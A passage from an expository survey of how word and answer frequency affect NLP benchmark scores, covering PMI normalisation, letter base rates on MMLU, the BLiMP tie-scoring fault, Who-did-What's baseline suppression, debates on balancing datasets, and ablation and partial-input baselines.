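PMI had the best score or tied for it on 62.5% of the 16 sets with this model, and on up to 87% with smaller versions of GPT-3. It helped most where the prior is misleading. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the answer the model rates most likely before seeing the question is right less than half as often as a random pick, and PMI raises accuracy by almost 25 points.

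PMI does worse than raw probability only on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the two tests where the prior does much better than chance. ARC-Easy also has school science questions, but many of its right answers are stock phrases, such as one about ocean water evaporating and then condensing. HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a text. GPT-2 wrote the wrong continuations, and many of them are strange in themselves, so how natural an ending sounds is a useful clue even without the preceding text.

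COPA and StoryCloze seem not to fit, since their priors are slightly better than chance and PMI still helps. But a weak clue can have too much weight. COPA has two options, and the likelier one beforehand is right 56% of the time, which is odds of about 1.3 to 1. If one option is 100 times as likely as the other beforehand, raw probability treats this as odds of 100 to 1. A partial correction might do better than either extreme:

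score(*y*) = ln P(*y* | *x*) − λ ln P(*y* | *u*), with λ between 0 and 1

Setting λ to 0 gives raw probability and setting it to 1 gives PMI. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) report in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that Malkin and colleagues had earlier got further gains by adding adjustable parameters to the PMI formula and tuning them on validation questions.

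Holtzman and colleagues did not include the CBT, but its frequency baselines suggest how PMI would affect accuracy on it. Removing corpus frequency, as PMI with a neutral prompt does, should lower accuracy only slightly on named entities, where corpus frequency barely beats chance, but would probably lower it more on verbs, where corpus frequency does far better than chance. A reference prompt containing the passage would probably lower accuracy on all four types of word, since context frequency beats chance on each of them. GPT-2's CBT scores come from raw probabilities, which keep the information from both kinds of frequency.

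### Synonyms or plain frequency?

Holtzman and colleagues attribute PMI's success to its correction of surface form competition. But an answer can also score low because it is rare, and dividing by the prior corrects that too.

Holtzman and colleagues tried to isolate the competition with COPA, which asks for causes and effects. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives the first ending a higher probability, although the second is right. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowers the log probability from about −16 to −20, although the meaning is almost the same. They then reversed the items, so that the model scores "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". The scored text is now the same for both options, so any synonyms compete with it in both cases.

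All the scoring rules except the prior alone give identical results on the reversed items. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the scored text has the same length and the same prior in both cases, so the results have to match. Comparing raw probability on the reversed and original items is a better check. Raw probability did better on the reversed items for four of eight models, the same for one and worse for three, with an average gain of 0.7 points. PMI gained an average of 2.9 points on the original items. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide part of the benefit, but plain frequency remains a plausible explanation.

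Wiegreffe and colleagues found that competition can't change a model's choice if the probability outside the candidate set is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates. For example, if a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other texts. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their total with "puddle" would be 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath".

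Listing the candidates in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. With the list and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of answers from instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. But putting more probability on the candidates did not always improve accuracy. Two models without this training, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate with the prompt that put the least probability on the candidates.

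PMI raised accuracy whenever the prompt did not list the candidates. When the prompt did list them, PMI generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which do best with the list. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI for plain language models without a list, and no normalisation for instruction-tuned models with one. They also point out a drawback unrelated to synonyms, which is that PMI lowers the score of an answer that suits many different questions, because such an answer has a high prior.

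### Choosing a correction for each test

These choices can change a score by many points, so Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard, *OLMES*, that specifies them for ten common tests. They compared the corrections on 15 models, with five solved examples in each prompt. The table shows average accuracy and the correction they chose for nine of the tests.

| Test | Raw | Per character | PMI | Choice |
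|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.0% | 42.5% | 54.1% | PMI |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7% | 47.3% | 49.0% | PMI |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% | PMI |
| MMLU | 39.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% | Per character |
| Social IQa | 51.5% | 57.4% | 53.0% | Per character |
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 74.5% | 61.2% | Per character |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0% | 78.7% | 70.0% | Per character |
| PIQA | 76.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | Per character |
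| BoolQ | 77.4% | 77.8% | 70.5% | Raw |

The results agree well with those of Holtzman and colleagues, although most of the models are newer. PMI again gains over 20 points on OpenBookQA and loses 7 on ARC-Easy. Gu and colleagues chose PMI for the three tests whose answers tend to contain unexpected words. On the tenth test, WinoGrande, the candidates have different beginnings but the same continuation, so normalisation makes no difference.

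Their choices mostly follow the highest score, with some allowance for computing cost. The highest score is not necessarily the best measure of understanding, because keeping the prior also raises scores on tests whose right answers are common phrases. On BoolQ, however, they rejected the option with the highest average. Its answers are "yes" and "no", and dividing by characters helps slightly only because "yes" is one letter longer. PMI lowers the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on BoolQ from 87.5% to 67.0%. One possible reason is that the neutral prompt has no solved examples, so it may measure a different preference for "yes" or "no" from the one in the full prompt.

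For stronger models, evaluators now largely use a format that labels the candidates A, B, C and D in the prompt and asks the model for a letter. The length and rarity of an answer's wording then no longer affect the score directly. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% when the answer texts were scored. The eight weakest models were close to chance with letters and did better with answer texts, so OLMES uses both formats and reports the higher score.

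### Letters have frequencies too

In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) examined how a model's preference for certain answer letters affects its score on MMLU, a test of four-option questions on 57 subjects. To measure this preference without asking a question, they used a prompt in which all four options read "choice" and averaged the results over all 24 orders of the letters. Every model they tested preferred A.

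They then rearranged the options in MMLU to make four versions, each with a different letter that is never the right answer. A model that always answers A scores 0% on the version where A is never right and about 33% on each of the others.

| Model | MMLU | Never A | Never B | Never C | Never D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
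| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 44.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-2 almost always answered A, and its score on the ordinary test is about the share of questions whose correct answer is A. Mistral's score fell 12 points when A was never right, while Llama 3's fell little. Moore and colleagues propose taking the lowest of the four scores as the result. Unlike the frequency of a name in a story, a letter's base rate carries almost no information here, since each letter is right for 23% to 27% of questions on average, so removing its influence should lose almost nothing.

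The effect of a letter's base rate proved difficult to remove. Moore and colleagues tried prompts that end in "answer choice A is the", "answer choice B is the" and so on, and compared the probability that the next word is "best". The model always scores the same word, so the letter's own probability drops out, as an answer's prior does in the reversed COPA items. This weakened the link between a letter's base rate and accuracy for every model except Llama 3. But Mistral's score fell to 10.7% on the version without A, compared with 30% to 34% on the other three, so it still strongly favoured A even with the letter in the prompt. Accuracy on the ordinary test also dropped, from 57.4% to 34.1% for Llama 3.

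All these models have around 10 billion parameters or fewer, and the prompts contained no solved examples. The effect may be smaller in today's leading models.

### How far word frequency alone goes on recent tests

BabyLM is a competition for language models trained on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in its smaller track. One of its tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

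Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, tried a rule that adds up a score for each word based on the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. The rule ignores word order, yet it got 66.3% on BLiMP using the 10-million-word corpus. Their best LSTM got 66.1%, their best n-gram model got 63.4%, and GPT-BERT, a transformer, got about 80%.

The rule's success came from a fault in the marking. In 22 of BLiMP's 67 subtasks, both sentences contain the same words in a different order, so the rule gives them equal scores, and the evaluation program counted ties as correct. On the other 45 subtasks, the rule scored 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. Averaging 100% on the 22 subtasks with 49.8% on the 45 gives the rule's overall score of 66.3%. Păpușoi and Nisioi then built a dummy model that always produces ties, and the 2025 version of the program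 scored it at 100%.

The same rule scored 66.1% on a supplement with questions and dialogues, where GPT-BERT scored between 58.8% and 63.3% when trained on the same corpus. Păpușoi and Nisioi give no corrected figure for the supplement, so it is unclear whether ties inflated this score too.

Word frequency matters more when a test compares sentences with different words. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, removes its effect by taking the model's log probability for the sentence, subtracting the log probability based on the words' corpus frequencies alone, and dividing by the sentence's length. One study found SLOR the best predictor of how acceptable people find a sentence, but a later paper, *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019), reports that SLOR did poorly with its models.

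The two sentences in each BLiMP pair share most of their words, so the effect of a rare word should largely cancel out. White and Arase checked this in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* (March 2026) with FreqBLiMP, a version of BLiMP that controls word frequency. A program replaces nouns, verbs and adjectives with words from a chosen frequency range and keeps the grammatical contrast. For example, "Irene hired that man" becomes "Irene revitalized that procurator", and its ungrammatical partner becomes "Irene revitalized those procurator".

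| Words inserted | Occurrences per million words | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BLiMP) | Mostly common words | 79.7% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Common | 4 to 100 | 72.5% | 73.8% | 72.7% | 75.3% |
| Rare | 0.16 to 1 | 71.7% | 72.8% | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| Very rare | 0.016 to 0.1 | 70.8% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 74.9% |

Going from common to very rare words lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.2 points. The rarer words made the sentences much less probable, but had almost no effect on how strongly the models preferred the grammatical sentence to the ungrammatical one. The correlation between word frequency and the size of that preference was below 0.015 for every model. Replacing the original words with other common ones lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.2 points, probably because many of the new sentences make little sense.

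The effect of rare words varied with the type of grammar. Accuracy on agreement between words like "those" and their nouns was 3.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones, while accuracy on pairs such as "He is tough to work with" and "He is likely to work with" was 2.8 points higher. These results show that rare words have little effect on the models' accuracy, but White and Arase did not test how well a rule based on word frequency alone would score on FreqBLiMP.

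## Can a benchmark be built without the frequency signal, and should it be?

Designers can try to build a test on which counting mentions doesn't help, instead of adjusting a model's scores. *Who did What* describes such a test, made from news articles. Picking the most frequently mentioned person was originally right on 61% of the questions. The designers removed half the questions to bring this down to 33%, about the same as guessing.

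### How Who-did-What forms its questions

The designers started from Gigaword, a large archive of newswire articles. A program picked an article at random, took its first sentence and removed one person's name, along with any description attached to it. "President Obama met yesterday with Apple founder Steve Jobs" becomes "President Obama met yesterday with XXX", so "Apple founder" can't give the answer away. For the passage, the program searched the archive for a second article on the same events, published within two weeks of the first. It skipped articles with a sentence too similar to the question, since a reader could find the answer just by matching words.

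The candidates are the people named in the passage, except those who appear in the question. In one question, the football manager Juande Ramos hints that he will let an unnamed player leave Tottenham if "the Bulgaria striker" is unhappy. The passage, about a Tottenham match, names Ramos, Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. Ramos is in the question, so only Keane and Berbatov are candidates. The answer is Berbatov, whom the passage connects with reports of a move. The test therefore already makes the exclusion used in the exclusive-frequency rule that Hermann and colleagues tried on CNN.

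The program dropped questions with fewer than two or more than five candidates. The remaining questions have 3.4 candidates on average. Chance accuracy is 32%, slightly above 1/3.4 because the number of candidates varies between questions.

Counting worked so well before the filter partly because first sentences tend to be about prominent people. The search probably strengthened the signal, because the removed name was one of the search terms and search engines generally rank an article higher if it repeats them often.

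### Capping four rules at chance

The designers applied baseline suppression to four simple rules.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First person named in the passage | 60% | 32% |
| Most frequent person in the passage | 61% | 33% |
| Likeliest name according to a 5-gram model | 53% | 33% |
| Most common last name in the archive | 43% | 32% |
| Random guess | 32% | 32% |

Each question belongs to one of 16 groups, depending on which of the four rules answer it correctly. Let T(C) be the group that exactly the rules in the set C get right. The designers gave each group a keeping rate α(C) between 0 and 1, and chose the rates that keep as many questions as possible:

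maximise *N* = Σ_C α(C) |T(C)|

on the condition that no rule *i* is right on more than a share *k* of the questions kept:

Σ_(C containing *i*) α(C) |T(C)| / *N* ≤ *k*

They set *k* to chance accuracy. Within each group, the choice of which questions to drop is random.

The smallest possible loss from suppressing a single rule is easy to calculate. If the rule is right on a share *p* of the questions and chance accuracy is *c*, then bringing it down to chance means that the questions it gets wrong must make up at least 1 − *c* of the filtered test. Even if all of those questions stay, the filtered test is at most (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*) the size of the original. For the most-frequent-person rule this is 0.39/0.68, or 57%, so suppressing that rule alone removes at least 43% of the questions. Suppressing all four rules removed 49.9%. The other three added so little to the loss presumably because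 they are right on many of the same questions. For example, the person an article names first is often the one it names most.

Capping a rule's score at chance does not remove all the information in the counts. In the invented passage with ten names, the most frequent name is the answer 35% of the time. If a filter cuts this to 10% and keeps all other questions, the second most frequent name becomes the answer 26% of the time, up from 19%. A reader could then beat the 10% expected by chance by always choosing the second most frequent name. The designers don't report how well this rule does on Who-did-What.

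The cap also applies to the test as a whole, not to each list length. Suppose counting was right on 70% of the two-candidate questions, and the filter kept 30% of the ones it got right and all of the ones it got wrong. Counting would then be right on only 41% of the remaining two-candidate questions, so the less frequent person would be the better guess. A partial-input baseline that is given the passage but not the question could detect this kind of leftover signal.

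### Did the filter hurt the readers that add up mentions?

The designers ran four neural readers on the filtered test and compared their scores with the published CNN scores. The Attention Sum and Gated-Attention readers add up the attention on each candidate's mentions. The Attentive Reader and the Stanford Reader, a simplified version of it by Chen, Bolton and Manning, first combine the passage into a single vector.

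| Reader | CNN | Who-did-What | Drop in points | Drop, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-Attention | 74% | 57% | 17 | 36 |
| Attention Sum | 70% | 57% | 13 | 32 |
| Attentive | 63% | 53% | 10 | 31 |
| Stanford | 73% | 64% | 9 | 25 |

People found the filtered test easier than the readers did. Two annotators got 84 of 100 questions right.

The two summing readers lost the most, and the Gated-Attention Reader fell from first place to a tie for second. The designers suggest that the summing readers lost more because they use the answer's frequency directly. This is plausible, given how the sum works, but the comparison is only weak evidence for it.

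Chance accuracy is about 4% on CNN and 32% on Who-did-What, so raw accuracies on the two are not directly comparable. The last column of the table corrects for this by giving each reader's gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain, (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance). The Attention Sum Reader falls from 69% on CNN to 37% on Who-did-What, and the Attentive Reader falls from 61% to 31%. After this correction their losses are almost equal, although only the Attention Sum Reader adds up mentions.

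The designers also gave the readers different versions of the text, replacing names with markers for the Attentive and Stanford readers but keeping the real names for the two summing readers. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (Onishi, 2020), a thesis by one of the designers, reports that the Stanford Reader scored 45.8% with real names and 64.5% with markers. The Attention Sum Reader scored 58.8% with real names, 13 points higher than the Stanford Reader on the same text.

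The two kinds of reader may not even differ much in how they use frequency. The Stanford Reader scores candidate *a* by comparing the candidate's vector **e**(*a*) with the blend of the passage vectors **h**_t, weighted by attention α_t:

score(*a*) = Σ_t α_t (**e**(*a*) · **h**_t)

Onishi found that the dot product **e**(*a*) · **h**_t in a reader trained on CNN averaged 10.7 at positions where the article mentions the candidate and −0.6 elsewhere. The score is therefore roughly 10.7 times the total attention on the candidate's mentions, which means the reader has learned pointer sum attention rather than having it built in. If so, suppressing frequency should hurt the Stanford Reader about as much as the others.

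Later results from the Gated-Attention Reader also count against the designers' explanation. Dhingra and colleagues kept the pointer sum in their final version but changed how the query filters each word, added a component that processes names letter by letter, and started from word vectors trained on other text. With the same training questions, the final version scored 68.0%, 11 points above the early version and 4 above the Stanford Reader. Adding a feature that marks which passage words also occur in the question raised this to 71.2%. The early version's low score may have had more to do with rare names than with frequency.

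Who-did-What also has far fewer training questions than the CNN and Daily Mail sets. Its strict training set has 128,000 questions, and the designers also offer a "relaxed" set of 186,000, to which they applied less suppression. The two summing readers gained 2 and 3 points from the relaxed set, and the other two gained 1 and 2, even though the simple rules work better on it than on the test questions, which might be expected to mislead a reader that relies on counts.

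A cleaner experiment would train a reader once and compare its accuracy on questions from before and after the filter, but the designers don't report one. Onishi found that the Gated-Attention Reader improved from 59.6% to 72.8% when given markers for names and four extra pieces of information about each word, including how often it occurs in the passage and where it first occurs. Counts may therefore still be useful after suppression, but there are no separate scores for the four additions.

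### Balancing the answers and matching the distractors

Designers can also control how often each answer is correct. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) does this for a test of facts that a language model has picked up in training, such as the capital of Uganda. The questions come without a passage, so only corpus frequency matters. In the older LAMA test, "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on, so a model that always gave that answer would score 72% on them. The imbalance arose because a random sample of database entries included many small Antarctic islands.

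In BEAR, every answer to a given type of question is right equally often. The test has 7,731 questions of 60 types, and random guessing scores 4.7%. Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models, which scored between 11.4% and 66.9%. The models scored lower on BEAR than on LAMA for the types of question that both contain. Wiland and colleagues attribute this to the balanced answers and to the removal of giveaways, such as asking which company makes the Apple Watch. They rank the candidates by raw probability, so with balanced answers, a model's general preference for common answers is more likely to lower its score than raise it.

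The same method would work for the prepositions in the CBT. If a designer made each preposition the right answer as often as any other on the list, corpus frequency would be useless. The method would not remove the context frequency signal. Counting within the passage picks a different name in each story, so balancing how often "Cropper" is the answer over the whole test would make no difference.

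Removing the context-frequency signal would require distractors that occur in the passage as often as the answer does. But other names rarely occur as often as the main character's. The names in the story about Esther occur 4, 3 and 1 times, so no two of them match. In the invented passage, only names mentioned once or twice have the same count as another name. A test with matched distractors would therefore consist largely of questions about minor characters.

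Another option is to add questions. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes how VQA 2.0, a test with questions about pictures, pairs each question with a second picture that changes the answer. A reading test could instead ask two questions with different answers about each passage. A rule that ignores the question gives the same answer both times, so it can't get more than half of them right. With one question for each of ten candidates, such a rule would get exactly 10%. This keeps the main characters in the test, but somebody has to write the extra questions, because each passage in a book has only one next sentence.

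### Filtering with a trained model

Who-did-What's designers had to name the rules they wanted to suppress. Adversarial filtering avoids this by training a model on the questions and removing those it answers easily, whatever cue it uses. However, the filter can miss cues that the model doesn't learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky list the best scores on tests built with this method or a similar one, at release and a year or two later. The best score rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG, from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande.

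Schwartz and Stanovsky see an arms race in which larger models pick up ever subtler cues. The scores alone don't show this, because larger models may also score higher by understanding more. But Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-3 easily beat chance on HellaSwag without reading the beginning of the text, so at least one cue survived there.

### Why new names leave the counts intact

Replacing names with markers, as in the CNN questions, stops a model from using some shortcuts. But the replacement has to be consistent, or the reader couldn't tell that two sentences are about the same person. WikiHop's masked version uses "random but consistent placeholder tokens", according to *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018). If "Cropper" occurs four times and "Baxter" once, replacing them with ent7 and ent2 preserves those counts, so any rule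 that uses only the counts will make the same choice as before.

This is why counting still gets a third of the CNN questions right. Counting never worked on WikiHop, where Welbl and colleagues report that it scored 10.6% with real names and 13.9% with placeholders. The masking removed the advantage of guessing the most common answer, but it did not lower the counting score.

In their placeholder experiment on the CBT, Hill and colleagues tested all four types of word.

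| Missing word | Real words | Placeholders | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 0.666 | 0.581 | 8.5 |
| Common noun | 0.630 | 0.473 | 15.7 |
| Verb | 0.690 | 0.474 | 21.6 |
| Preposition | 0.703 | 0.522 | 18.1 |

Scores fell least on names, as we would expect if most of the useful information about a character is in the passage. A placeholder for "teacher" or "said" removes both the word's meaning and its corpus frequency, so the larger drops don't tell us how much each contributed. The 0.581 on names doesn't show that the network was counting, since it could still use the words around each placeholder, and counting alone scores much lower. Still, testing with anonymised names doesn't resolve concerns about context frequency, because it removes most of the other cues but preserves that one.

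### Should every predictive cue go?

Researchers disagree about whether to remove such cues at all. They have mostly argued about single words, but the arguments carry over to counts.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should reveal anything about the answer. If there are two possible answers *y*, each should have a probability of 0.5 given any one feature *x*_i:

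p(*y* | *x*_i) = 0.5 for every *i*

Film reviews containing the word "amazing" are usually positive, but the word can also appear in a sarcastic review or after "not", so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that a program for sorting reviews should use the word, and object only to treating the program's success as evidence of understanding.

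They also show how hard their condition is to meet. Suppose the people who collect reviews start from a balanced supply but reject a fraction *r* of the negative ones that contain "amazing", and draw again. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is then 1/(2 − *r*), or 56% if *r* is 0.2. Collecting more reviews the same way doesn't reduce the imbalance and only makes it easier to detect, because 56 positive reviews out of 100 could easily be luck but 5,600 out of 10,000 could not. Filters can help, and Gardner and colleagues found far fewer telltale words in a filtered part of SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But they find it unsatisfying to throw out whole questions because of one feature. The word "nobody", for example, is so one-sided in SNLI that a strict filter could remove it almost completely.

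Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that balancing single words is not enough and that balancing everything leaves nothing to learn. To illustrate the second point, they use a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the answer is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The data already meet Gardner's condition because neither input predicts the answer by itself, though the two together do. Balancing the pairs would mean adding each pair again with the opposite answer, and then no model could learn the rule. In text, a phrase like "very good" can mislead just as "good" can, so it isn't clear where the balancing should stop.

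Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfectly balancing a dataset is desirable. People rely on defaults when they lack information, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would never learn these defaults. By the same reasoning, a reader who isn't sure which character a sentence is about might sensibly assume that it is the main one. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some misleading cues and can help models generalise. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, which they don't want models to use as defaults.

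Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, suggests a way to decide which cues to remove. In a set of restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive verdict. If we change "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing", the verdict stays the same, but if we change "amazing" to "greasy", it flips. Eisenstein wants to remove cues like "pizza", which predict the answer without affecting it. He uses a small artificial grammar to show that words which reveal nothing about the answer will be "vanishingly rare" in realistic language, so picking out the harmful cues takes knowledge of the task and can't be done with a statistical test alone.

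In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make a similar distinction. A film's title is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a model should ignore it, and balanced training data can make it do so. The word "not" doesn't determine whether a review is positive, but nobody can judge the sentence without it. Joshi, Pan and He find that balancing doesn't make a model equally accurate with and without "not", and that erasing the word from the model's internal vectors considerably harms its performance.

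Joshi and colleagues also found that two tests for the same shortcut can disagree widely. Both tests used pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, but in which the second doesn't follow from the first. The same model got 56.2% of these pairs right on one test and 93.6% on the other, whose sentences were more like the model's training data. A low score on a test without a given cue may therefore be caused by something else the designers changed, as it probably is in the comparison between CNN and Who-did-What.

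### Both sides on the Children's Book Test

Eisenstein's criterion is easy to apply to the story about Esther. Suppose we add three sentences in which Mr. Cropper remarks on the weather. His count rises from four to seven, but the man who exaggerated is still Mr. Baxter. Replacing some of Cropper's mentions with "he" doesn't change the answer either. Like "pizza", and unlike "greasy", the count can change without changing the correct answer, so it is a fair target for removal.

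This argument treats the query as fixed, but an author who writes three more sentences about Cropper is also more likely to name him in the next one. If the task is to predict how the story continues, the count is evidence, and a good predictor would use it whenever the query leaves room for doubt. It often does, since even people who had read the passage got 18% of the names wrong. Hill and colleagues designed the CBT to test language models, which predict text. The case for removing the signal is therefore strong if the score is meant to measure whether a model can work out from the text who did something, but weak if it is meant to measure prediction.

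The share of questions lost also depends on which cue is suppressed. Counting gets 33.5% of the CBT's names right, so capping its accuracy at 10% would leave up to 74% of these questions (0.665/0.9). That loss seems acceptable. But Who-did-What also suppressed a 5-gram model, and such a model scores 76.8% on the CBT's prepositions. The same cap would leave at most 26% of those questions, mostly ones where the neighbouring words point to the wrong preposition or to several. The neighbouring words are most of what there is to understand about a preposition, so Schwartz and Stanovsky's warning applies fully here.

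For names, researchers can get the effect of the filter without deleting anything. They can score a model separately on the questions where the most frequent candidate is right and on the rest, then give the two groups weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A model that gets 90% on the first group and 60% on the second has an ordinary score of 70% and a reweighted score of 63%. The counting rule's score falls from 33.5% to 10%.

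Like the filter, this still leaves an advantage for the second most frequent name. Dividing each question's weight by the number of times the passage mentions the answer would remove that advantage too, if a name's chance of being the answer is proportional to its count. However, the score would be less precise. In the invented passage, the five names with a single mention are the answer only 19% of the time, but they would carry half the weight.

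## How much of a reported gain comes from frequency?

The simplified Recurrent Entity Network scored 13.2 points higher on names than the general one, and Henaff and colleagues attributed this to frequency. Two overall scores can't confirm that explanation. To test it, researchers can leave the counts out of a model, hide the question from it, or compare its answers one by one with those of a counting rule. These methods take little work, but each measures something slightly different from the effect of frequency. Changing the number of mentions and checking whether the answer changes is more direct, but it takes more work.

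### Leaving the count out of a classifier

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) built a simple classifier for the news questions. It uses a set of decision trees to score each candidate on eight features, such as how often the candidate occurs in the article and whether the words next to one of its mentions match the words next to the gap. They measured the classifier's accuracy on the 3,924 CNN validation questions, first with all the features and then with each one left out.

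| Feature left out | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | |
| Match of neighbouring words | 60.5% | 6.6 |
| Number of mentions | 63.7% | 3.4 |
| Distance from the question's words | 65.4% | 1.7 |
| Same grammatical link as the gap | 65.6% | 1.5 |
| Position of the first mention | 65.9% | 1.2 |
| Shares a sentence with a name or verb from the question | 66.0% | 1.1 |
| Whether it occurs in the question | 67.0% | 0.1 |
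| Whether it occurs in the article | 67.1% | 0.0 |

Without the number of mentions, the classifier gets about 133 fewer questions right. Only the match of neighbouring words matters more.

But frequency may contribute more than 3.4 points, because other features contain some of the same information. A candidate with many mentions tends to appear early in the article, and one of its mentions is more likely to be next to the right words. The table has an example of such overlap. Skipping names that occur in the question adds about 6 points to the counting rule's score on CNN, yet the classifier loses only 0.1 points without the feature that marks whether a candidate occurs in the question. The distance feature probably supplies the same information, since a candidate that occurs in the question is at distance zero from one of the question's words.

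Counting alone gets 30.5% of the validation questions right, which is about 26 points above chance. Adding frequency to a classifier that already has all the other features improves accuracy by 3.4 points. Both figures are valid measures of how much frequency contributes. Another option is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features might be added, but with eight features this takes 256 classifiers.

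The method also needs a model that receives the count as a separate input. A neural reader computes any frequency information it uses from the text, so there is no single input to remove.

### Hiding the question from a reader

With a neural reader, researchers can remove part of the text instead. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* with the Gated-Attention Reader, which sums attention over each candidate's mentions. For a passage-only version, they gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer. For a question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidates among them. The last column of the table gives the scores of the counting rule from earlier studies.

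| Test | Full input | Passage only | Question only | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | 74.9% | 40.8% | 50.6% | 33.5% |
| CBT, common nouns | 70.7% | 36.7% | 54.0% | 28.1% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 38.3% | 25.6% | 33.2% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 52.2% | 41.8% | 33% |

The passage-only reader beats the counting rule on every test, so it must be using more than the counts. The difference is largest on Who-did-What, where the reader got 52.2% right even though the designers had removed questions until counting did no better than chance. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised attributes of particular people. A reader trained on newswire could learn, for example, that a head of government is more often the answer than a police spokesman. It can't do this on CNN, where markers replace the names, and its lead over counting there is only 5 points.

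Characters in the CBT's test books don't appear in its training books, so memorised names can't help much. But a trained model can learn that "course" and "right" are never the answer to a question about a name, and it may learn to prefer characters from the last few sentences. The 40.8% on names therefore estimates the accuracy achievable from all the cues in the passage together, and frequency is only one of them.

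We also can't subtract 40.8 from 74.9 and credit the remaining 34 points to the link between question and passage. Subtracting the question-only score instead would give that link only 24 points. The two partial scores add up to 91.4%, well above the full score, so many questions must be answerable either way.

Kaushik and Lipton recommend that anyone who reports an improvement also report scores with only the passage and with only the question. Otherwise, they argue, we can't tell whether a new model is better at matching the question to the passage or just better at guessing from the passage. For the Recurrent Entity Network, this would mean training both versions with random queries. If the simplified version still led by 13 points, its advantage would have little to do with the query. If the lead disappeared, better use of frequency alone could hardly explain the gain, because a network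 can count mentions without a query.

A partial-input score is only informative if the model is good enough. Kaushik and Lipton also report that another network did as well on CBT names with only the last sentence of the passage (22.8%) as with all 20 sentences (22.6%), which they take as a sign that the test may not need the whole passage. But both scores are far below the 33.5% from counting, so this network failed to use even the simplest information in the other 19 sentences.

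### Why a low partial-input score does not clear a test

A passage-only reader that scores no better than chance shows only that this reader found no useful cue in the passage alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) illustrates this by adding a code letter to each sentence in SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A with B means that the second sentence follows, A with F means that it contradicts the first, and A with D means neither. With C or E in place of A, the meanings of B, D and F are rearranged. Each letter occurs equally often with all three answers, so a model that sees only one sentence can't do better than chance, but a model that sees both can get every question right without understanding either sentence.

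Feng and colleagues found a weaker effect of this kind in the real SNLI. A model given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6%, correcting a net 15% of the model's errors. In one of the corrected examples, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly answers that the sentences contradict each other, apparently because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

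Frequency can also combine with the question. The rule that skips names in the question and then picks the most frequent remaining candidate needs both the passage and the question, so a passage-only reader can't learn it from CNN. A reader might also learn to pick the most frequent woman whenever the sentence with the gap contains "her", which takes a little grammar but no understanding of the story. On a test with as many questions about women as about men, a passage-only baseline would fail to detect much of this rule's success.

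### Why a high partial-input score is not always a flaw

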